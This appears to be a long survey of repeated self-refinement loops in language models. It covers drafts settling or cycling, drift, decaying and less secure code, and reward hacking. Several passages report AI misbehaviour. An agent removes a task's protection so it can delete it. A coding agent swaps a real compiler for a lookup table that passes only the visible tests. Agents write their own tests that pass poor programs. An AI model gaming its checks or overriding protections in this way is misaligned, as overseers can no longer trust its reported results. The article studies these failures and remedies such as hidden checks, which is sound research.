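Revising is better when the draft is mostly right, would take a lot of computation to reproduce, and has a fault the model can find. Suppose a program has 20 functions, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A fresh program is completely right only about 12% of the time. If a draft has one faulty function and the tests identify it, rewriting that function succeeds 90% of the time and takes about a twentieth of the computation. Even if the tests don't identify the faulty function, a loop could rewrite each function in turn, run the tests, and undo every change that doesn't make them pass. This would also succeed 90% of the time, using about as much computation as writing one fresh program.

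Revising loses its advantage if the whole design is wrong, because every function then has to change and the draft can lead the model to repeat the mistake. It also loses its advantage if the loop has no way to separate good changes from bad ones, because it may then damage the 19 functions that work.

Pointing out an error doesn't always make revision better than starting again. In puzzle tests by Stechly and colleagues, when the model was told its first error, revision clearly beat fresh attempts in Blocksworld but not in graph colouring.

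A loop can revise some drafts and start again on others. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* suggests that weaker models should repair errors that are easy to diagnose but start again when a test shows only that the result is wrong. A loop can also keep part of a draft. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes Thought-ICS, a method that finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps everything before it and samples a new continuation from there. This removes the wrong steps from the prompt, so they can't influence the next attempt.

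## What happens to a text, a program or a proof over many rounds?

Most of the experiments described so far ran a loop for a few rounds and compared the last answer with the first. Longer runs tend to end in one of three ways. The draft can settle at a fixed point, where the model returns it unchanged or almost unchanged. It can drift, so that each version follows sensibly from the one before but the latest no longer does what the user asked. Or it can get worse. These outcomes can overlap. For example, the summing function from earlier could lose its last term and then settle, staying wrong in the same way for ten rounds.

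### Settling

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each, with its extended reasoning switched off. The researchers measured the size of each revision by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives

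$$\Delta_t = \frac{\text{edits}(y_t, y_{t+1})}{\max(|y_t|, |y_{t+1}|)}$$

They ran the loop at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, which removes almost all the randomness, the first revision changed about 5.9% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached an exact fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, after 4.7 rounds on average.

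A text can still change after a round that leaves it unchanged. At the default temperature, 19 of those 47 abstracts changed again in the last round. Even at temperature 0, four did.

The average size of a revision at the default temperature closely follows the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c$$

with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070. The part above the floor, c, shrinks by about 60% per round, so the curve gives changes of 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four revisions and then levels off near 0.7%. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, that floor is about ten characters per round, enough for a hyphen here and a synonym there. The curve has three adjustable constants and only ten averages to match, so the close fit is good evidence of a fast decline but weak evidence that the decline is exactly exponential.

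This suggests a stopping rule that doesn't require a judge. The loop stops when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the characters and alter the word count by less than 3%. For an abstract of 200 words and 1,400 characters, that means fewer than 28 character edits and fewer than six words gained or lost per revision. At the default temperature, the average abstract met this condition from about the third revision. The word-count check is meant to separate small surface edits from cuts and additions, and requiring two revisions guards against stopping after just one round with few changes.

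The prompt made settling more likely because it included instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and revise only for a genuine improvement. The abstracts had also been published, so there was less to change than in a rough draft. A smaller run on 15 abstracts from 2020, before such models were in common use, settled almost as fast, so the result doesn't depend on authors having polished their abstracts with a language model.

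It is much less certain that the settled versions were better. A single judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts, and preferred the tenth every time. On a five-point scale, its average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after one revision and to 5.0 after ten, and its score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and then to 5.0. Most of each gain came after the first revision, although by then the text had almost stopped changing. The paper doesn't report whether the versions were shown in random order, and if the order was fixed, the judge might have favoured the last version. No human expert checked whether the revisions preserved the meaning.

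Code can also settle over repeated rewrites. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 short pieces of Java for readability, five times each. In the early rounds, the model renamed variables, split the code into more methods and removed comments. Later rounds changed little. The same thing happened when the starting code had meaningless names or no comments, which suggests that the model moves towards a particular style of readable code from many starting points. Prompts that focused on naming sometimes made it rename things back and forth. Each round also broke a few programs, and such errors can accumulate. If each round breaks 1% of the working programs and nothing repairs them, about 10% are broken after ten rounds.

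### Going round in circles

A loop can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. One sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh version, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, the model used "protection" and "overpowering" instead, and in the ninth it went back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

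To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(y_t, y_{t-2})$$

Here yₜ is the text after t rounds, d is the same normalised edit distance as before, and the average runs from the third paraphrase to the last. For English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. A high score doesn't prove there is a cycle, because a text that never changes would score 1. Comparing every pair of versions gives better evidence. The odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones, and the two groups differed.

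Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that strongly favors certain wordings will tend to go back to A. The instruction also matters, because a model told to reword a text can't output it unchanged. When the researchers added the previous version to the prompt, so that the new one had to differ from both texts, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

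The pattern persisted when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts and when they alternated among four models, so it doesn't come from one model alone. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. But part of the regularity comes from the set-up. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. When they chose at random among the ten instead, the cycle weakened.

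The researchers found similar cycles when they asked models to polish a paragraph (τ = 0.86). Polishing is close to what many refinement loops do, whereas paraphrasing doesn't aim to improve the text. A rule that stops the loop when edits fall below a certain size won't end a two-step cycle, because consecutive versions keep differing by more than that threshold even though the loop produces nothing new. A loop that also compares each draft with the one from two rounds earlier would detect the cycle.

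### Drifting

Small changes in a consistent direction can add up to a large change in a text. In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the result with the original. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran this game with language models over 50 steps in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Each model received only the previous model's text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

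They looked for attractors, values that a property moves towards wherever it starts, by fitting a straight line to the first and last texts of many chains:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If the slope s is 1, the final texts differ as much as the starting texts did. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value. Suppose that, for positivity on a scale from −1 to 1, I is 0.6 and s is 0.1. A text that starts at −0.8 then ends at 0.52, and one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.68, so the difference between them shrinks from 1.6 to 0.16.

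Open-ended instructions produced stronger attraction than constrained ones, and toxicity had a stronger attractor than length. Texts after many steps often differed significantly from those after one, so checking only one revision can miss a bias that becomes obvious later.

Like the paraphrasing models, these models were not told to improve anything. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) asked four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) to improve their own output. They ran 12 turns on 50 problems in each of three areas: scientific ideas, programs for data analysis, and competition mathematics. The model wrote a draft in the first turn, and in each later turn it received its previous output and one instruction. Some instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"), and others named a goal, such as novelty or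 practicality for an idea.

One scientific idea began with the keyword "ocean currents" and the instruction to make it more novel and surprising. Claude's draft proposed swarms of small sensors that would follow currents and map them. The sensors became engineered plankton in the second turn and quantum-entangled organisms that sensed the past and future in the third. The twelfth version described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A model judge raised its originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 over the first three turns and lowered its feasibility score from 5 to 1. Each step followed the instruction, but the original request was for a good scientific idea, which had to be feasible as well as original. The model no longer had that request in its input.

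Javaji and colleagues measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the first and current versions. A score of 0 indicates the same meaning, and higher scores indicate a greater difference. With the novelty instruction, Claude's ideas ended at an average of 0.73 and Llama's at 0.38. Claude was still introducing new material at the end, since 84% of the short phrases in its twelfth version had not appeared in any earlier one. Llama mostly repeated itself, with only 8% new phrases in its twelfth version, although its text had grown to more than 16 times its original length.

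When Claude was told to make its ideas more practical, they reached nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn. So a long loop can improve a text, provided the instruction names a quality the user wants more of.

### Programs that stop working

The programs fared worst. Claude's first drafts passed their tests in up to 90% of cases, but pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth turn and didn't recover. The programs also grew to about 44 times their original number of lines when Claude was told to make the code better, about 14 times when it was told to maximise speed, and 10 times when it was told to maximise readability.

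The experiment's design may explain part of this collapse. From the second turn on, the model saw its last program but not the problem the program was meant to solve, which Javaji and colleagues intended as a stress test. The problems come from DS-1000, a benchmark in which the answer is a short piece of code that has to work with other code supplied in the question. Without the question, the model can't determine which variable names the tests depend on or what form the result must take. If it turns three correct lines into a general-purpose tool with its own function names, the tests can fail even though the method is still right. The experiment therefore can't show how much damage the same model would do if it could still see the problem.

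The collapse wasn't universal either. In one run, Llama rewrote a correct plotting program 11 times after being told to make it better. Two versions failed, one because it used an undefined name and the other because of an unclosed quotation. Later rewrites fixed the errors, and the other ten versions passed. But the model kept making tiny changes for speed that the task didn't need, and the judge's score for how well the solution suited the problem fell from 7 to 1.

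### Flaws that tests may not catch

A program can also become less secure while still working. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions. The researchers then looked for security flaws with automatic tools and by hand.

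| Instruction | Flaws found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Improve it | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three. One program that read from a database initially had a standard protection that kept user input separate from the database command. By the second round of general improvement, the model had simplified the code and removed the protection. By the fourth, it was building commands by joining text, which can let attackers insert their own commands. When told to make another program faster, the model began by removing the check that keeps data within its allotted memory. Both programs could still give the right results with ordinary inputs.

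Requests for better security made the code more secure in 27% of rounds, mostly the first three. They led to simple repairs such as checking inputs and handling errors. In later rounds, the model introduced subtler flaws by adding layers of encryption and validation or by replacing standard security code with its own. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds in a row without human review.

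The programs in the table aren't directly comparable, because a request for new features makes a program longer and gives it more places to go wrong. Flaws rose by about 14% for every 10% increase in complexity. The experiment also had no comparison with human programmers, who might have introduced some flaws while adding the same features. But new features can't explain the "make it more secure" row. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar result from 96 chains of revision by GPT-4o, in which security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt asked for stronger security. The paper attributes this to "specification drift". In its account, the model has to balance several goals in every round, and it can gradually sacrifice security for the others if security appears only as a request in the prompt.

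### Agents that build on their own code

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results might be weak evidence about current coding agents. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 problems with three to eight stages each. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own code from the previous stage to meet it. The agent never sees the tests. In one problem, it builds a program that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, then a more powerful kind of search, and later three further languages. An agent that designed its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

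This isn't quite a refinement loop, because each round brings a new requirement instead of a critique. But the agent does live with its earlier drafts, and the researchers tracked two signs of decay in them. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function f gets a weight

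$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent then patches 44 more lines and ten more paths into the large function, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

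Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem with eight stages, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated nearly the same few lines for each of seven options. No agent passed every test in any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. That figure is low partly because each stage repeats all earlier tests, so an early mistake that the agent never fixes counts against every later stage.

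For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in these projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, so human code also decays, but less often than the agents' code. The researchers also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. This is harder to interpret, because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history may be a minor fix.

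Telling the agent to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code helped from the start but mostly didn't slow the decay. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also reduced the share of stages in which the code passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last under this instruction.

### A surprising rise in mathematics

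Javaji and colleagues conclude from the results with ideas, code and mathematics that unguided refinement goes through three phases: the model converges on a plausible answer, drifts, and then collapses into something stable but unproductive. But their results in mathematics don't fit this pattern. Averaged over five instructions, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over 12 turns, and Claude's from 32.4% to 45.2%. Most newly solved problems came in the last five turns, when the collapse should have set in.

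The instruction made a large difference. Llama reached about 82% when told to explain each step in more detail, 44% with "make it better", 34% with "improve it", and no more than about 22% with "refine it" or a request for a different method. The researchers suggest that explaining more leads the model to expand its reasoning until it finds a correct path.

An 8-billion-parameter model reportedly solved 7% of hard competition problems at first and 82% after explaining itself. This result calls for caution because it runs against most of the evidence on intrinsic self-correction. After the first turn, the model could see the problem only as far as its own solution restated it. By the twelfth turn, only about 1% of the short phrases in its detailed explanations were new. Correcting an answer can take a very small change, but it is hard to see how so many solutions became right while their text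 hardly changed. Another model, Gemini, graded the attempts. It received all 12 together with the correct answer. If longer and more confident explanations made it more lenient, the scores would rise without any change in the mathematics. Checking the final answers with an ordinary program would settle whether the gain is real.

In one run, Claude found a correct argument and later abandoned it. In the problem, two whole numbers are linked whenever their sum is a perfect square, and the task is to find the smallest n for which all the numbers from 1 to n are connected, directly or through a chain. The answer is 14. With the numbers up to 13, the group 2, 7 and 9 is cut off from the rest, and 14 joins the two groups because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25. Claude got this wrong in its first two turns. In the third, it found the links through 14, and it kept the right answer for four turns while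 being told to improve the solution. In the seventh turn, it claimed that the numbers up to 14 were not connected and changed its answer to 15, which it defended until the end.

### What decides the outcome

Whether the model can still see the task seems to matter a great deal, although none of these experiments varied this alone. The fastest collapse came in a loop that hid the task. In *RefineBench*, the model answered a user over five turns of one conversation, with the task still in view, and unguided revision changed scores by less than three points in either direction. The two studies used different problems, so this comparison is only suggestive. Keeping the task in view is also not always enough, because the agents in *SlopCodeBench* had a full specification at every stage and their code still decayed.

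Specific instructions protect the quality they name but can worsen others. Asking for novelty made ideas less feasible, and asking for speed made code less memory-safe. Vague instructions let the model choose what to improve, and it often seems to treat a bigger output as a better one. The effects of exact wording can be hard to predict. "Refine it" kept Claude's ideas closer to their previous versions than "make it better" did, but code grew 44-fold under both instructions.

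A loop that can reject a revision is better protected against bad ones than a loop that relies on the wording of its prompt. None of the loops in this section rejected revisions. With an ordinary set of tests, a loop could have kept Claude's first programs, 90% of which passed, and discarded the later versions that failed, even if the model got no better at revising.

But the test has to measure the property at risk. A program that had lost its memory check would still pass tests of ordinary behaviour, so a loop that revises security-critical code also needs tools that look for such flaws. The problem about perfect squares had no obvious test. Ending the loop once the text stopped changing would not have helped, because the loop had settled on the wrong answer. A majority vote over the 12 turns would also have returned that answer, 15, but a short program that checked the links between the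 numbers would have returned the correct one, 14.

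## Does a rising score mean a better output?

The score used in an acceptance test can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where training can teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward. A refinement loop can have the same effect without training, because the prompt includes the judge's comments and the model writes each revision to satisfy them.

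Suppose a judge scores essays accurately, except that it adds half a point for every sentence about a lesson learned. Its feedback is to add more reflection, and the author adds one such sentence each round. After five rounds, the score has risen by 2.5 points, but the essay is no better. The risk is greater when the same model writes and judges, since a model that scores these sentences too highly will probably also tend to write them.

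### Selection by luck

A score can also rise by chance. Suppose a model writes five drafts of equal quality, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 above the true quality. With 32 drafts, it will be about 2.07 above. A loop that returns its highest-scoring draft will therefore seem to have improved the text even when it hasn't.

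Scoring the winning draft again removes the effect of luck if the noise is different each time, but not the effect of a blind spot, because a judge that overvalues sentences about lessons learned will overvalue them again. Exploiting a blind spot can also make a text worse, whereas a lucky choice among equally good drafts can't. In practice, drafts differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually real. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of five drafts scores on average 1.64 above the mean, and about half of that is a real difference in quality.

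### Essays with the same author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) studied a loop that started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge used a rubric to score the essay from 1 to 10, both overall and on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. It also suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. Each revision replaced the previous draft whatever it scored, so the scores couldn't rise just because the loop kept drafts that had scored well by luck.

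The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three raters scored each essay, and no rater saw two essays from the same series. A separate copy of the model, called the offline judge, also scored each essay without seeing any earlier rounds.

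With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop at first gave scores similar to the human scores. Its scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. For grammar and punctuation, scores from both the humans and the judge in the loop kept rising. For the other qualities, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

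One of the GPT-3.5 essays is about a student who leads a school choral speaking team. After the first revision, the judge asked for more about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author reworded the opening paragraph, added two closing sentences saying that the experience shaped the student's understanding of leadership and later approach to challenges, and left the rest alone. The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9 and the detail score from 8 to 9. When the author then returned the essay unchanged, the judge lowered the detail score to 7. The judge seems to have rewarded the author for following its advice here, but its scores were also noisy.

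Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the offline judge was also the same model and didn't inflate its scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' scores also depended on the conversation history. It was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was no longer statistically significant when one role was given more rounds than the other.

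It is unclear why different histories would help. A judge might reward an author for following its earlier advice when it can see that advice, but the judge could also see earlier rounds in the mixed settings. Each setting had only 23 series of essays, so the test could have missed a smaller gap.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less. It rated the middle versions higher than the humans did, but the human scores also rose towards the end. A simple precaution for both models is to have a fresh copy of the judge score the current draft without the loop's history in its context.

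### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own work. They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for an output and the output's true quality:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i)$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for output i and θᵢ is the true quality, as judged by a person or an independent measure. The researchers ran up to ten rounds of refinement with six models on translation, constrained generation and mathematics. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts one point and each major error subtracts five, down to a minimum of −25.

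One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first translation describes "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". A human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", along with a few other words, but it still wrote about rats and still reversed the meaning. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to a perfect 0.

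A human rater also scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models before and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while quality did not measurably improve. The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. This could make a mistranslation more misleading, because awkward wording can alert a reader to a problem.

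Some of the increase in bias comes from the loop's acceptance test. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher, so the model's score could never fall, and random errors in its scoring would push it up even if the output didn't improve. In another experiment, models wrote several translations of each sentence and picked the one they rated highest, without revising any. Llama 2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32.

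When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations in their own style, the quality fell and their bias rose. They weren't choosing among drafts, so luck doesn't explain everything.

Accurate feedback made a large difference. Xu and colleagues gave a separate model the correct translation and had it report the location, type and severity of each error, without supplying the correction. With these reports, GPT-4 raised its score on the sentence about mice from −11 to −1 in two revisions. A correct translation isn't normally available, but the result shows that GPT-4 could fix errors it had failed to notice.

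### When the score leaves something out

Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, use the same term for a different problem. They study loops that pass through the outside world. In one type, which they call output-refinement, a model might write a Twitter post, then use its earlier posts to write a new one that attracts more engagement. The posts can become more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

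In policy-refinement, the model changes how it acts instead of what it writes. For example, an agent told to delete a list of tasks may find that one task is protected and try to remove the protection so that it can delete that task too.

In the essay experiment, the judge's score and the human score were meant to measure the same thing, and the judge's was wrong. An engagement score can be perfectly accurate and still lead to harm, because it leaves out toxicity. If H is how well the agent does its task and S is how safely it acts, Alexander Pan's form of reward hacking after t rounds is

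$$H_t > H_1 \quad \text{and} \quad S_t < S_1$$

A more accurate judge of essays would reduce the first problem, but measuring engagement more accurately wouldn't reduce the second and might make it worse by giving the model more precise feedback on what attracts attention.

Alexander Pan and colleagues found that both kinds of side effect increased with more rounds of feedback. In the slides for their talk, *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, they report that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. They say prompts can fail because people may forget to mention a safety requirement, and because models may not follow the requirements people do mention. They recommend testing models over more rounds, with unusual observations and several feedback loops running at once.

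In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and tried a remedy called LLM-based Constraint Optimization. The model first lists three to five safety constraints for the task, then writes several candidates, combines the best and rewrites the worst. A second model chooses a candidate that balances safety and effectiveness, or stops the agent if every candidate breaks the constraints.

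| Model | Toxicity rose, no protection | Toxicity rose, LCO | Unsafe actions, no protection | Unsafe actions, LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

The toxicity columns show the share of runs in which posts tended to become more toxic. If toxicity varied only at random, about half the runs would show a rise, so the baseline is 50%. GPT-3.5 was only slightly above it without protection, while GPT-4 and the very large Llama model were far above it. These results support the claim that scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

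The evidence on prompting is more mixed. A prompt that put safety ahead of the task cut GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe actions as much as LCO did, but it lowered GPT-4's rate only to 16.2%. In the toxicity test, the same prompt lowered GPT-4's rate from 76% to 70%. Asking GPT-4 to write its own constraints, which is the first half of LCO, lowered the rate to 41.7% and accounted for most of LCO's total effect. Specific constraints seem to work better than a general instruction to put safety first.

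LCO's results need some caution. It uses a program that scores toxicity to help choose among posts, so it partly selects for lower toxicity. The paper also gives two different rates of unsafe actions for GPT-4 with LCO, 7.0% in the main results and 0.7% in a comparison of the method's parts. With three candidates, the agent made about 24 model calls per task instead of five and used nearly five times as much text. GPT-4's helpfulness fell slightly, from 7.6 to 7.3.

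### Faster programs that aren't faster in use

Reward hacking also affects newer models working on code, where the score comes from running a program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) measured this by having agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 improve programs over 100 steps. In 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent tried to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast the program ran by itself, while the researchers also measured whether the program sped up the training of a complete model. In ten ALE-Bench tasks, which include scheduling and packing problems, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, while the researchers used the full set.

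In 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the real one didn't. On KernelBench, the mismatch grew with more steps. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

These figures count every mismatch as reward hacking, whatever its cause. Some of the programs did exploit the measurement, but a program can also really be faster without speeding up training, if it does only a small part of the training work. On ALE-Bench, picking the program that does best on a few test cases partly selects for luck. The results show that the visible score was a poor guide, but not how often the agents were exploiting it.

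### The compiler that was a lookup table

*SpecBench* (2026), from the same researchers, tests agents on 30 larger programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a full specification and tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, without adding new requirements. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}$$

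In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. Instead, it used an existing compiler to work out what each visible test program should print, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised the test programs and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search's acceptance test selected the lookup table over this better program because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

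Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a program failed because its features worked separately but not together. In one database, the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups each passed their own tests, but a query that used all three failed. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The gap is therefore a broad measure, because a genuine but unfinished program can also fail the hidden tests, which are harder because they combine features. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. But when the gap is large, passing the visible tests is still weak evidence that the program is ready to use.

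Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, and weaker models tended to have larger gaps. The largest gaps also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Giving the agent tests that combined features reduced the database task's gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the compiler task's gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when an agent can meet the requirement but doesn't know to aim for it, and can make the result worse when the requirement is too difficult.

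Incorrect tests, which often led Reflexion to revise correct programs, still mislead recent models when they revise code, as *COBALT* (2026) reports.

### Asking the agent to check for reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues had the agent periodically review its changes and scores for signs that it was exploiting the test, a method they call retrospection. On KernelBench, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when there was a 15% chance of a review after each step, and to 59.1% when a review followed every new best score.

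However, the rate was slightly higher with a 10% or 20% chance of a review than without reviews. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% don't, so some of the improvement may be noise. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The reviews added no new tests and didn't change the score, so the agent still had to use its own judgement to notice the problem.

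### Keeping the final check hidden

Agents that write their own tests can get perfect scores on them with very poor programs. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had models write programs to play Atari games, then revise both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games. But in the actual games, its programs scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Seaquest, worse than random play (−20.7 and 68.4).

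The paper gives a mathematical reason why more careful self-testing may not be enough. Let α be the chance of rejecting a revision that is no worse than the current version, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the agent's evidence looks in the two cases. It is 0 if good and bad revisions produce the same evidence and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The agent can reduce both only by getting evidence that separates good revisions from bad ones more clearly.

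Guo and colleagues therefore added a hidden check called SEAL. It runs the new and current programs on games the agent can't see and rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the program passed. In Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5, this raised GPT-5.5's average from 7.4 to 15.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 7.9 to 30.0. When GPT-5.5 used its own tests to accept or reject revisions, it scored 7.2, so the benefit came from the hidden games, not just the ability to reject programs. Showing GPT-5.5 the hidden scores reduced its average to 8.3. Each average comes from only three runs, and results varied widely for some models.

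*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. The system kept a rewrite only if it achieved a new best score on hidden data, which happened seven times. On 38 KernelBench cases not used in the selection, the original agent's programs showed reward hacking in 55% of cases and the final agent's in 32%, a drop of nine cases. The researchers can't tell which rewrites caused the drop.

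Hiding the score doesn't prevent selection by luck. If 99 rewrites were all equally good, the best would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky result could make a worse agent the starting point for every later rewrite, so they also tested the final agent on four benchmarks they hadn't used for selection. It matched or beat the company's hand-built agent on those benchmarks.

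SEAL's check also tolerates small losses, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that passing such a check doesn't prove that the program is improving. If the check allowed a 5% loss each time, ten accepted revisions could in principle reduce a program's score by about 40%. Comparing each revision with the best earlier version, as well as the current one, would prevent these losses from adding up.

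Even an accurate hidden check can lead to a bad choice if using the new version changes the conditions it has to work in, as when a post changes how other people respond. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and Zhao (2026) tested this with two simplified card games and a set of simulated social situations. In 51 of 90 cases, no update that scored best on the check was among the best once the agent used it.

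## Does a refinement loop turn a text generator into an agent?

A language model that answers one prompt writes a text and stops. In a refinement loop, the same model's successive drafts can score higher step by step. The whole system may therefore pursue a goal that the model alone did not, depending on what counts as pursuing a goal.

### Accounts of optimisation and agency

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. We rank every possible outcome by preference and count how many are at least as good as the one achieved:

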